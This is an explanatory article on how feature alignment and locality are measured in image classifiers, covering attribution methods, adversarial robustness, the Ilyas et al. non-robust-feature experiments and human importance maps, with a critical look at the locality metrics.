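# Locality and feature alignment in image classifiers: how they are measured, and whether training for them improves robustness

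## What it means for a classifier to use the features people use

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "anchor". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights until the network's labels match those people gave to a large collection of example pictures. It rewards correct labels regardless of which parts of a picture produce them, so a network can reach high accuracy using parts or patterns that no person would use. Feature alignment is the degree to which a model's output depends on the input features a person would use for the same task. Researchers study how to measure it, and whether training a network for it, or for resistance to small disturbances of the image, improves the network without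 making it less accurate.

*On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models*, Wang's doctoral thesis (Carnegie Mellon University, 2023), illustrates the problem with a photograph of a cat. A network that labels the photograph correctly may respond to the cat's face and eyes or to the blanket behind it. If most cats in the collection lie on blankets and couches, both kinds of network score well on test pictures from the same collection, so test accuracy does not distinguish them. The difference appears only in pictures of cats in other settings.

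Wang uses "output alignment" to mean that a model's labels agree with a competent person's labels on all inputs, including untested ones. The term is narrower than "alignment" in debates about chatbots because it concerns labels and not ethics. Users of a classifier want output alignment, but nobody can verify it because nobody can collect a human label for every picture the classifier might be given. Wang therefore turns to feature alignment, which researchers can examine on the pictures they have. For example, reliance on the blanket can show up in an ordinary cat photograph before anyone has found a photograph on which the network fails. He calls feature alignment "likely to be necessary" for output alignment but says it may be insufficient.

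Some machine-learning researchers also use "feature alignment" in an unrelated sense, for methods that match a network's internal features with one another, such as the intermediate values computed from a clean image and from a distorted copy. These methods don't compare the network's features with the ones people use, so a network's features could match closely even if it relies on parts of the image that people would ignore.

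### Scores, gradients and attributions

A network computes a score, or logit, for each class and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_c e^{z_c}$.

The input gradient of a class score contains one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that value increased slightly. If a toy network's cat score is 0.2 times the brightness of the face plus 0.9 times the brightness of the blanket, its gradient is (0.2, 0.9). This shows that the score depends mostly on the blanket, even when the label is right. In a real network, the gradient varies from image to image and describes how the score responds only to very small changes to that image.

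An attribution gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is called a saliency map when displayed as a picture. Other attributions also use the network's behaviour on inputs further from the image. Measuring alignment requires comparing an attribution with a human standard. Wang's locality score uses the box that people drew around the labelled object.

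### Adversarial perturbations and robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, chosen to change the network's label. An attacker can find one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the network's probability for the correct label falls. PGD takes several steps, each moving every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. Whenever the total change exceeds a set limit, PGD pulls the result back within it.

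Researchers usually state the limit in one of two ways. The L∞ limit caps the largest change to any pixel value, so a limit of 4/255 allows each value to move by at most four steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squared changes), so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. CIFAR-10, a common test set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values per image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly across the image changes each value by about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

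*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), points out that most networks tolerate strong random noise, yet an attacker can find a tiny change to virtually any image that alters the network's label. This means the boundary between two labels lies far from the image in most directions but very close in a few.

Three accuracies follow from this:

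- Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack of bounded size.
- Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation of the stated size changes the label.

The true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy may be too high because an attack can miss a perturbation, and certified accuracy may be too low because a proof can fail for an image that is safe. A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack used, the limit on perturbation size and how that size was measured. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that some defences only block one particular attack and leave the decision boundary unchanged.

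The best-known remedy is adversarial training, which means training on adversarially perturbed images generated during training. It replaces the ordinary goal (a low average loss) with a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the weights, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\varepsilon$ the size limit and $L$ the loss. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most, usually with a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that perturbation. TRADES, a variant, adds a separate term to encourage consistent predictions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say that adversarial training can take up to fifty times as much computation as standard training in some cases, and that resistance to one kind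 of perturbation may not carry over to another.

A regulariser is a term added to the training loss to favour models with a chosen property. Training then minimises $L + \lambda R$, where $R$ measures how far the model departs from the property and $\lambda$ sets how much that departure counts. The oldest regularisers penalise large weights. Others penalise sharp curvature of the loss around the training images, to try to make the model robust without generating attacks. A regulariser used on top of adversarial training should be compared with adversarial training alone, because almost any method beats an ordinary network on robust accuracy.

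### Why researchers read sensitivity as misalignment

An adversarial perturbation changes the network's label but goes unnoticed by people, so it presumably alters features that the network uses to recognise the object and people do not. Wang likewise traces adversarial vulnerability to features that mean nothing to a human viewer. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call adversarial examples strong evidence that networks and people generalise from different information in the same data.

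The reasoning has a gap, because a label that flips under a tiny perturbation might reveal a flaw in the network's function near that one image and little about the patterns the network ordinarily relies on. Many early accounts treated adversarial examples as flaws of this sort, caused by limited training data or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue against these accounts by citing how regular adversarial examples are. A perturbation computed for one network often fools another trained on the same data, and a single fixed perturbation can change the labels of a large share of all images. If these flaws were accidental, one would expect them to differ more from network to network.

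### Learning from patterns people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested the matter by experiment. Their "features" are not pixels. A feature in their sense is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and unit variance; the degree of furriness would be one. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho$ for some $\rho>0$. It is robustly useful if a correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

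$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Useful, non-robust features help on clean images, but an attacker can turn them against the label. Standard training makes no distinction between the two kinds, since both lower the loss.

One experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. The researchers used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each CIFAR-10 training image from a different, randomly chosen one. They altered the starting image's pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original, then gave the result the original's label. Traces of the starting image remain, but they carry no information about the label. The researchers then trained a new network on the rebuilt images by standard training, without adversarial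 examples. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one. The sizes in the table are L2 limits.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, size 0.25 | Robust accuracy, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
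| Standard, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training data produced considerable robustness, though much less than adversarial training did, and lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. But they obtained the same results with new networks of a different architecture, which suggests that the images don't simply encode the old network's weights.

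The better-known experiment did the reverse, leaving only non-robust features to learn from. For each training image, the researchers picked a wrong target class and computed a small perturbation (L2 size 0.5 on CIFAR-10) that made a standard network assign that class. They stored the perturbed image under the target label. To a person, the resulting images look unaltered but mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

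In one version the target class was random, so the visible content of a picture did not predict its label. On CIFAR-10 the fresh network reached 63.3% clean accuracy, against 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version every class was shifted to the next one. Visible content then consistently predicted the wrong label, so a network that learned from it should have scored below chance on the real test, but the fresh network reached 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with shifted ones, against 96.6% after ordinary training. These results are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original categories that make up the nine classes are dogs. If the test images follow those proportions, a classifier that always predicted "dog" would score well above one in nine.

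As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with a robust network, and the fresh CIFAR-10 network then reached 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. The 25.2% suggests that perturbations of this size can also carry a little visible information about the target class, which may account for some of the 63.3% in the original random-target experiment. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small leak of this kind. In the shifted version, using visible content would have lowered a network's accuracy, so the 43.7% reached there is stronger evidence that standard training picks up predictive patterns in ordinary photographs that people do not see.

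Adversarial perturbations need not all work through such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to adversarial examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network can learn nothing that carries over to real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Low robust accuracy is therefore an imperfect indicator of misaligned features, because some of the errors may come from defects peculiar to one network.

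The experiments also affect what we can expect from explanations. Some attribution methods smooth or filter their output until it looks sensible to people. Ilyas and colleagues argue that if the network relies on patterns people can't see, such a method hides what the network uses, and that only a change in training can yield explanations that are both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. Much of the later interest in training for alignment is based on this argument.

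### Is feature alignment necessary, and is it enough?

Wang supports the necessity claim only by arguing that a model that does not use similar features cannot be mimicking people. How far this holds depends on which images are used to judge the mimicry. It fails on ordinary test images, which resemble the training set, because a network can evidently agree with people on them without using the features people use. A standard CIFAR-10 network agrees with the human labels about 95% of the time but loses nearly all of that accuracy to changes nobody can see.

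Output alignment, however, covers all possible inputs, so the claim is nearly true by definition. If a network depends on an irrelevant feature strongly enough to change its label on even one input, it does not fully agree with people. Suppose that swapping the blanket for grass changes the network's label from "cat" to something else. A person still sees a cat, so the network lacks output alignment even if that picture never appears in any test. The same is true if a perturbation too faint to see changes the label.

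Attributions can also pick up dependence that never changes a label. Adding the same quantity, such as the brightness of the blanket, to all of a network's class scores leaves the label and the softmax probabilities unchanged, but the gradient of the cat score now highlights the blanket. Wang notes that a model's outputs need calibrating before the model is compared with a person, for instance by converting scores to probabilities. That conversion removes this problem, but two classifiers can still agree on every label and differ in their probabilities, and hence in their gradients. A poor attribution is therefore a reason to look for failures on unseen images, but it does not prove that they exist.

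Feature alignment is not sufficient either. A network might use the ears and muzzle of a cat, as a person would, and still label it "fox"; Wang grants that the steps from features to label may differ even where the features agree. It is also unclear what counts as a "feature". A measure that checks only where the important pixels are will count a network as aligned if it uses a faint texture in the cat's fur that people cannot see, because the texture is on the cat. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe may be of this kind.

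Robustness does not guarantee feature alignment either. Wang gave a certifiably robust handwritten-digit classifier a picture of an anchor with various kinds of noise added. It classified the resulting pictures as 4, 6 and 9, with a guarantee in each case that no small change to the picture would alter the answer. To Wang they looked like noise, though the last faintly resembled a 0. Similarly, a robust classifier for cats and dogs can assign either label to pure static, or "dog" to a wolf, provided the picture lies far enough from the boundary between the classes. A person would decline to answer, but robustness training does not teach a network when to do so.

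## Locality: how the score is defined and computed

Wang gives a formal definition of feature alignment that nobody can compute, then replaces each part of it with something measurable. The resulting score is called locality, and how well it tracks feature alignment depends on those replacements.

### A definition of importance

Wang writes $f$ for the network and $f^*$ for the unknown function by which a person turns an image into a score for each class. An image is a list of pixel values $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$. The value $x_j$ is "ρ-important" to $f^*$ for class $y$ if

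$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N}\big[(x_j+\epsilon)\, f^*_y(x_1,\dots,x_j+\epsilon,\dots,x_d)\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is a distribution of random changes $\epsilon$ to that one pixel value, and $\rho$ is a threshold. Replacing $f^*$ with $f$ defines importance to the network. The choice of $\mathcal N$ matters because a class score can rise when a pixel brightens slightly and fall when it brightens a lot. Importance therefore depends on the range of changes, which Wang calls the neighbourhood.

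Wang describes the expression as a correlation between the pixel and the output, but as printed it isn't one. If the random changes average zero, the left-hand side splits into two terms:

$$x_j\,\mathbb{E}[f_y]\;+\;\mathbb{E}[\epsilon f_y]$$

The first term is the pixel's brightness times the average class score, and only the second depends on whether the output changes with the pixel. For example, a toy cat score of $10+2x_1$ ignores a second pixel, $x_2$. For an image with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, and changes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expression equals 0.02 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, which makes the ignored pixel 500 times as important as the one that affects the score. If $\mathcal N$ shrinks to no change, only $x_j f_y(x)$ remains, so with a positive class score and a threshold of zero, every pixel that isn't black counts as important.

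Subtracting the averages first would fix the definition, leaving the covariance $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon f_y]$. For small changes, this is approximately the variance of $\epsilon$ times the gradient of the class score at that pixel. Wang presumably intends this, since he goes on to use gradients. Ilyas and colleagues use a similar product but avoid the problem because their features have mean zero. The error does not affect Wang's published locality scores, which he computes from attributions rather than this formula.

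### From importance to alignment

To compare the network with a person, Wang builds a list of important pixel values for each. Its entry for pixel $j$ is

$$I^\rho_f(x)_j = x_j\cdot \mathbb{1}[\,x_j \text{ is } \rho\text{-important to } f\,]$$

and he defines $I^\rho_{f^*}$ in the same way for the person. The network is (ρ, λ)-aligned if the two lists are similar enough on average over the images in the data distribution $D$:

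$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{similarity}\big(I^\rho_{f^*}(x),\,I^\rho_f(x)\big)\big]\ \ge\ \lambda$$

The similarity is a number between 0 and 1, and the definition does not specify the function used to compute it. Each entry has $x_j$ as a factor, so a black pixel's entry is zero in both lists even if the pixel is important.

Computing the network's list would require averaging over many altered copies of an image for each pixel value, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The person's list can't be computed at all, because nobody can write down $f^*$. Wang also objects that averaging over all images is as hard as checking output alignment directly. That seems a smaller problem, because a random sample can estimate an average, and his own results average over 1,000 images.

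In practice, the score uses an attribution as a proxy for what matters to the network and a rectangle around the object as a proxy for what matters to a person. It replaces the unspecified similarity with a measure of how much the two overlap.

### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Wang uses three attributions, which differ in the neighbourhood they describe. The saliency map is the gradient of the class score at the image itself:

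$$A_S(x)=\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

Wang calls the gradient's neighbourhood "hyper-local", and the gradient can be zero even for a pixel that matters. Suppose a class score $f(x)=2\min(x,0.5)$ depends on the brightness $x$ of one pixel, rising steadily until the brightness reaches 0.5 and then staying flat. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the pixel is responsible for the entire score.

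Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), use gradients from further away. The method starts from a baseline image $b$, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the image $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average for each pixel by the distance that pixel travelled:

$$A_{IG}(x)=(x-b)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y(r)}{\partial r}\bigg|_{r=b+t(x-b)}dt$$

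In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first 62.5% of the path from black and zero afterwards, so its average is 1.25. Multiplying by the distance of 0.8 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the score. More generally, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that the attributions of all pixels add up to $f_y(x)-f_y(b)$ for a differentiable network, a property called completeness. If the baseline's score is near zero, the method divides the whole class score among the pixels.

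A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), the method's inventors found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Wang uses 20, the bottom of that range.

The case for integrated gradients rests largely on axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet. For example, two networks with identical outputs on all inputs should receive identical attributions. The method's inventors claimed that it was the only one to satisfy a certain set of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples, but it proves uniqueness under each of four revised sets. One set consists of completeness, linearity, symmetric monotonicity and the requirement that a pixel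 the network ignores receives zero attribution.

The axioms leave the choice of baseline open, and that choice affects locality. A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because its value doesn't change between the baseline and the image. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit therefore gets no attribution, though Wang notes that the network might still be using noise there. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, illustrate the effect with photographs of dogs. A baseline of the opposite colour to the dog gave more of the dog's pixels a non-zero attribution, while a baseline of the same colour shifted attribution to the background. An overlap score would therefore have changed even though the network and the photograph were the same.

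### Boundary-based integrated gradients

Wang considers a black image too distant to explain how the network treats a particular photograph. A gradual path from black to the photograph crosses parts of the image space that have little to do with the photograph. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta introduced boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), which start instead from the nearest image that the network labels differently.

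The argument for this baseline is geometric. A linear two-class classifier has a flat decision boundary, and its gradient is the same everywhere and perpendicular to that boundary, so it points in the direction that changes the decision fastest. Many deep networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the network is a linear function. The space of images is therefore divided into regions where the gradient is constant, and the decision boundary is made of flat pieces that meet where units switch on or off.

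Within a region, the saliency map is perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if the region's linear function continued forever. If the nearest real boundary lies in another region, the saliency map can be perpendicular to a surface that does not exist. One remedy is to take the gradient at the nearest boundary point, which Wang calls a boundary-based saliency map. But this captures a single piece of the boundary, and even a small network has many pieces near any image. BIG averages over the regions between the boundary point $x_{adv}$ and the image:

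$$A_{BIG}(x)=(x-x_{adv})\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y(r)}{\partial r}\bigg|_{r=x_{adv}+t(x-x_{adv})}dt$$

Each region's gradient is weighted in proportion to the length of the path inside it. Completeness still holds, so the attributions add up to the class score at the image minus the class score at the boundary.

The geometry is less exact with more than two classes. The boundary between classes $y$ and $k$ is the set of points where $f_y=f_k$, so the gradient of $f_y-f_k$ is perpendicular to it. Wang's formulas use the gradient of $f_y$ alone, which can point in a different direction. A pixel that raises both scores equally doesn't affect which score is higher, but it still receives an attribution.

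Deng Pan and colleagues had proposed a similar method, adversarial gradient integration, which follows the path of a PGD attack. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta prefer a straight line because the attack's path can twist, and because a curved path breaks the symmetry axiom, which requires two interchangeable inputs to receive the same attribution.

### Searching for the boundary

Finding the exact nearest boundary point is as hard as proving that no smaller perturbation changes the label. For ReLU networks this is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Wang instead runs attacks and keeps the closest adversarial example found.

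For standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the search starts with PGD at a size limit of 36/255 (about 0.14). If the label doesn't change within 100 steps, the search tries again at 0.25, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. A second attack, Carlini and Wagner's CW, then looks for a closer adversarial example. Wang also tried AutoPGD but dropped it because it found no additional or closer adversarial examples.

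On a standard ResNet50, the search succeeded for 72.1% of images, at an average L2 distance of 0.548. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, alters each value by about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. For the other 27.9% of images, the method uses the last point PGD reached. The network still gives that point the original label, so the path starts short of the boundary and the resulting attribution does not meet the definition of BIG.

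Robust networks have more distant boundaries, so Wang, Fredrikson and Datta raised the limits to between 1 and 6 for them. The average distance was 2.6 for a ResNet50 trained against L2 perturbations of size 3, with a success rate of 74.1%. It was about 2 for two networks trained against L∞ perturbations, with success rates of about 99%. BIG's "local" neighbourhood is therefore around four times as wide for these robust networks as for the standard one. Differences in BIG between standard and robust networks reflect this difference in range as well as any difference in the features they use.

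### The object's box and the pointing game

On the human side, Wang uses the labelled object's bounding box. He decided against a survey because he needs only the object's location, which datasets such as ImageNet already record. An outline would be more precise, but he prefers boxes because they come with ImageNet's labels and because he is more interested in how alignment changes with training than in its absolute value.

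Scores that compare an attribution with a box predate the thesis. One example is the pointing game, which *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) credits to Zhang and colleagues. An attribution scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box, and the final score is hits divided by hits plus misses. Only the highest point in each map counts, so the rest of the attribution could lie anywhere without changing the score.

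Haofan Wang, Zifan Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replaced the single point with a share. Their "energy-based pointing game" adds up the map's values $L$ inside the box and divides by the total:

$$\text{Proportion}=\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{box}}L_j}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{box}}L_j+\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{box}}L_j}$$

The same method can score very differently on the two games. *G-CAME* (2023) applied both to explanations of object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. D-RISE, an existing method, put its map's highest point in the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of the map's total fell inside the box. *The Weighting Game* (2022) shows an example that scores 100% on the pointing game but 19.2% on a measure that accounts for the whole distribution.

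A score can use more than one point without using the whole map. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* counted only the strongest points, up to a chosen percentage of the map's total. Its method did worse than Guided Grad-CAM when that percentage was below 67% and better when it was above. Rankings of attribution methods can therefore depend on how much of the faint part of a map the score includes.

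Score-CAM is a gradient-free attribution method. It enlarges each activation map from an internal layer to the size of the image and uses it as a mask. The network's class score for the masked image determines that map's weight in the final sum. Score-CAM then sets negative values in the sum to zero, so the energy score is computed on a map with no negative entries.

Haofan Wang and colleagues ran eight attribution methods on a VGG16 network, using 500 ImageNet photographs that each had a single box for the target class. They left out photographs in which the object filled more than half the picture. The share of attribution inside the box ranged from 36.3% for the lowest method to 63.7% for Score-CAM, with the plain gradient at 41.3%, integrated gradients at 44.7% and Grad-CAM at 48.1%. The network and its features were the same throughout, so a locality score describes a network and an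 attribution method together, and the scores of two networks can be compared only when both were computed with the same method.

### Precision, recall and F1

The thesis adapts the energy score to attributions with negative values by discarding them. Wang sets the importance threshold to zero, so that what matters to the network is the positive part of the attribution, $A^+_j=\max(A_j,0)$. Precision locality is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, which is the energy score again:

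$$\text{Pre}(x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{box}}A^+_j}{\sum_{j}A^+_j}$$

Recall locality divides the same numerator by the total magnitude of all positive and negative attributions inside the box. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta had called it "positive percentage".

$$\text{Rec}(x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{box}}A^+_j}{\sum_{j\in\text{box}}|A_j|}$$

The F1 score combines the two and is low whenever either is low:

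$$F_1(x)=\frac{2\,\text{Pre}(x)\,\text{Rec}(x)}{\text{Pre}(x)+\text{Rec}(x)}$$

Suppose the attributions inside the box add up to +6 over the positive pixels and −2 over the negative ones, and those outside add up to +3 and −1. Precision is then 6/9 (0.67), recall is 6/8 (0.75), and F1 is 0.71. The table shows how these scores change with the attributions.

| Attributions | Inside the box | Outside the box | Precision | Recall | F1 |
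|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +6, −2 | +3, −1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Much stronger negative attribution outside | +6, −2 | +3, −100 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All signs reversed | +2, −6 | +1, −3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| One faint positive pixel and nothing else | +0.01, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither formula includes negative attribution outside the box. If brightening the background sharply lowers a network's cat score, the network depends heavily on the background, but its locality is the same as it would be without that dependence.

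The last row shows that "recall" is a misleading name. Recall locality measures only whether the attribution inside the box is positive, so one faint pixel on the cat's ear is enough for a perfect score. The name suggests a measure of how much of the object the attribution covers, because recall in ordinary classification is the share of relevant items that a method finds.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta also used a measure that does involve coverage, which they call "localization". It counts pixels and ignores the size of their attributions. The score is the number of positive pixels inside the box divided by the number of pixels that are inside the box, are positive, or both. A single positive pixel in a large box therefore scores close to zero. The thesis does not use this measure.

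### Scores expected by chance

The scores mean little unless we know what score attributions unrelated to the object would get. Suppose attributions have the same typical size everywhere, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. Let $b$ be the share of the image that the box covers and $S$ the total size of all attributions.

About half of $S$ is then positive, and a share $b$ of that half lies inside the box. Precision is therefore close to $(bS/2)/(S/2)=b$. Inside the box the attributions have a total size of $bS$, of which half is positive, so recall is close to 0.5. This gives

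$$F_1\approx\frac{2\cdot b\cdot\tfrac12}{b+\tfrac12}=\frac{2b}{2b+1}$$

Chance F1 is 0.29 for a box covering a fifth of the image, 0.50 for one covering half and 0.62 for one covering 80%. Wang leaves out images whose box covers 80% or more, so chance F1 on the remaining images can be up to 0.62, depending on the size of their boxes. The stricter limit in *Score-CAM* would cap it at 0.50. Wang reports an F1 near 0.5 for ordinary networks and takes it as a sign of weak alignment, but that score could be no better than chance if the average box covers about half the image.

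If the attribution signs inside the box stay evenly mixed, recall remains at 0.5, so F1 cannot exceed 0.67 even when all of the attribution falls on the object.

BIG needs a different chance level, because its construction favours positive values. Take a linear two-class network that assigns an image to the class if $f(x)=w\cdot x+c$ is positive. The nearest boundary point is $x-f(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$, and putting this into the formula for BIG gives

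$$A_{BIG}(x)_j=\frac{f(x)\,w_j^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

No attribution is negative, so recall is 1 for any choice of weights. The saliency map of the same network is $w$, and its recall is about 0.5 if the weights have random signs. In a deep network the signs are less regular, but an attack that lowers the class score still tends to move each pixel against its gradient, and the reverse of that movement times the gradient is positive.

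This probably explains much of the gap that Wang, Fredrikson and Datta measured on one standard ResNet50, where average recall was 0.50 for the saliency map and 0.87 for BIG. They suggest that part of BIG's advantage on this measure may come from the choice of baseline. If recall is 1 and precision is at chance, F1 is $2b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the fraction of the image inside the box, so a box covering half the image gives 0.67. A higher F1 for BIG than for a saliency map is therefore not evidence that BIG has located the object.

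Wang uses a network with random weights as a reference point and scores it with each attribution method. This is better than calculating the reference from a formula because it includes any bias in the attribution method. Even so, a network can beat the reference without recognising anything. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, so a network that responded most to the centre would gain precision.

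### What a negative attribution means

The recall metric penalizes negative attribution on the object, on the assumption that brightening one of the object's pixels should raise the class score. This is reasonable for handwritten digits that are always white on black, but it fails for most photographs. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Daniel Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball. The gradient would be positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one, even though the network is using the ball in both cases.

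The third row of the table shows an exact version of this case. One network recognises cats in ordinary photographs, and a second inverts the brightness of its input before passing it to the first. When the second network receives a photographic negative, it does the same computation and uses the same pixels as the first does on the original. But the gradient at every pixel has the opposite sign, so F1 under a saliency map falls from 0.71 to 0.36.

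Edges cause a milder form of the problem. A network detects the outline of an ear by comparing bright pixels on one side with dark pixels on the other, which requires positive weights for one and negative weights for the other. If these weights balance, recall is 0.5 even though every pixel involved belongs to the ear or its outline. Wang reads a recall near 0.5 as an almost even mixture of useful and "anti-useful" features inside the box, but we would also expect that recall from a network that detects shapes by their edges.

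With integrated gradients from a black baseline, a black pixel on the object gets an attribution of zero instead of a negative value, so it doesn't count towards precision or recall. With a white baseline, the same pixel would differ from the baseline by the maximum amount, and its attribution would have the opposite sign to the gradient. A black cat and a white cat can therefore get different locality scores even if the network recognises both by the same features.

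Taking the absolute value of the attribution would avoid these problems. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet. Precision would then be the share of total absolute attribution that falls inside the box, and negative attribution in the background would lower it. Recall would always equal 1, so it could be dropped.

### What the box leaves out

A rectangle fits few objects closely. A ball that touches all four sides of a square box leaves about 21% of the box as background, and a pencil lying diagonally leaves nearly all of it. If the cat from the earlier example lies on a blanket, much of the blanket may be inside the box, and a network that relies on that part gets full credit. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found many boxes in the data that were too large to isolate the relevant features, and others that missed some of the relevant objects. A network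 that responds to a cat outside the box loses precision even though it uses the right feature. Haofan Wang and colleagues acknowledged in *Score-CAM* that object outlines would give a more accurate measure than boxes.

The box also treats every part of the object as equally relevant. A person identifying a cat presumably relies more on its face than on its flank, but attribution on either raises precision by the same amount. Human importance maps, which record the parts that people find helpful, can capture this difference. People also sometimes use the surroundings, for instance to tell a distant boat from a floating log, but a network that did the same would score lower on precision.

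Wang would reply that he wants to compare networks rather than measure any one of them exactly, so a flaw in the boxes affects both sides of the comparison. This works if the flaw affects both networks equally. But suppose a new training method moves a network's attention from the blanket to the cat, both of which are inside the box. Feature alignment improves, but the total positive attribution inside the box, and therefore the precision, can stay the same.

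## Other measures of alignment, and tests of the measures themselves

A locality score depends on the box around the object and on the attribution, and either can make the score misleading. Some alternatives replace the box with human-made maps, or the attribution with an adversarial perturbation. Others use no attribution and measure how the network responds to changes in the image.

### Maps of what people find informative

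*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) collected human importance maps through an online game called ClickMe. Players saw an ImageNet photograph and its category, and painted the most informative parts with the mouse while a neural network tried to recognise the object from the painted parts alone. The round ended when the correct category was among the network's five best guesses, or after seven seconds. Faster recognition earned more points, which encouraged players to paint the most informative parts first.

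Between February and September 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 2.4 maps per image. The maps concentrate on the faces of animals, even snakes, and on the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles, so they are more specific than a bounding box.

Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players had learned to paint the parts of an image that help a network, which was a risk because a network's output decided each round. The 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their play and 53.61% in the second, so they did not improve with practice. On ten images, the maps also had a correlation of 0.59 with maps from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which both partners were human.

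The researchers checked whether players agreed by blurring the maps and computing the rank correlation between two players' maps of the same image. This correlation is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average over 10,000 images was 0.58. Maps of two different images had an average correlation of 0.18, presumably because players often paint near the middle of the frame.

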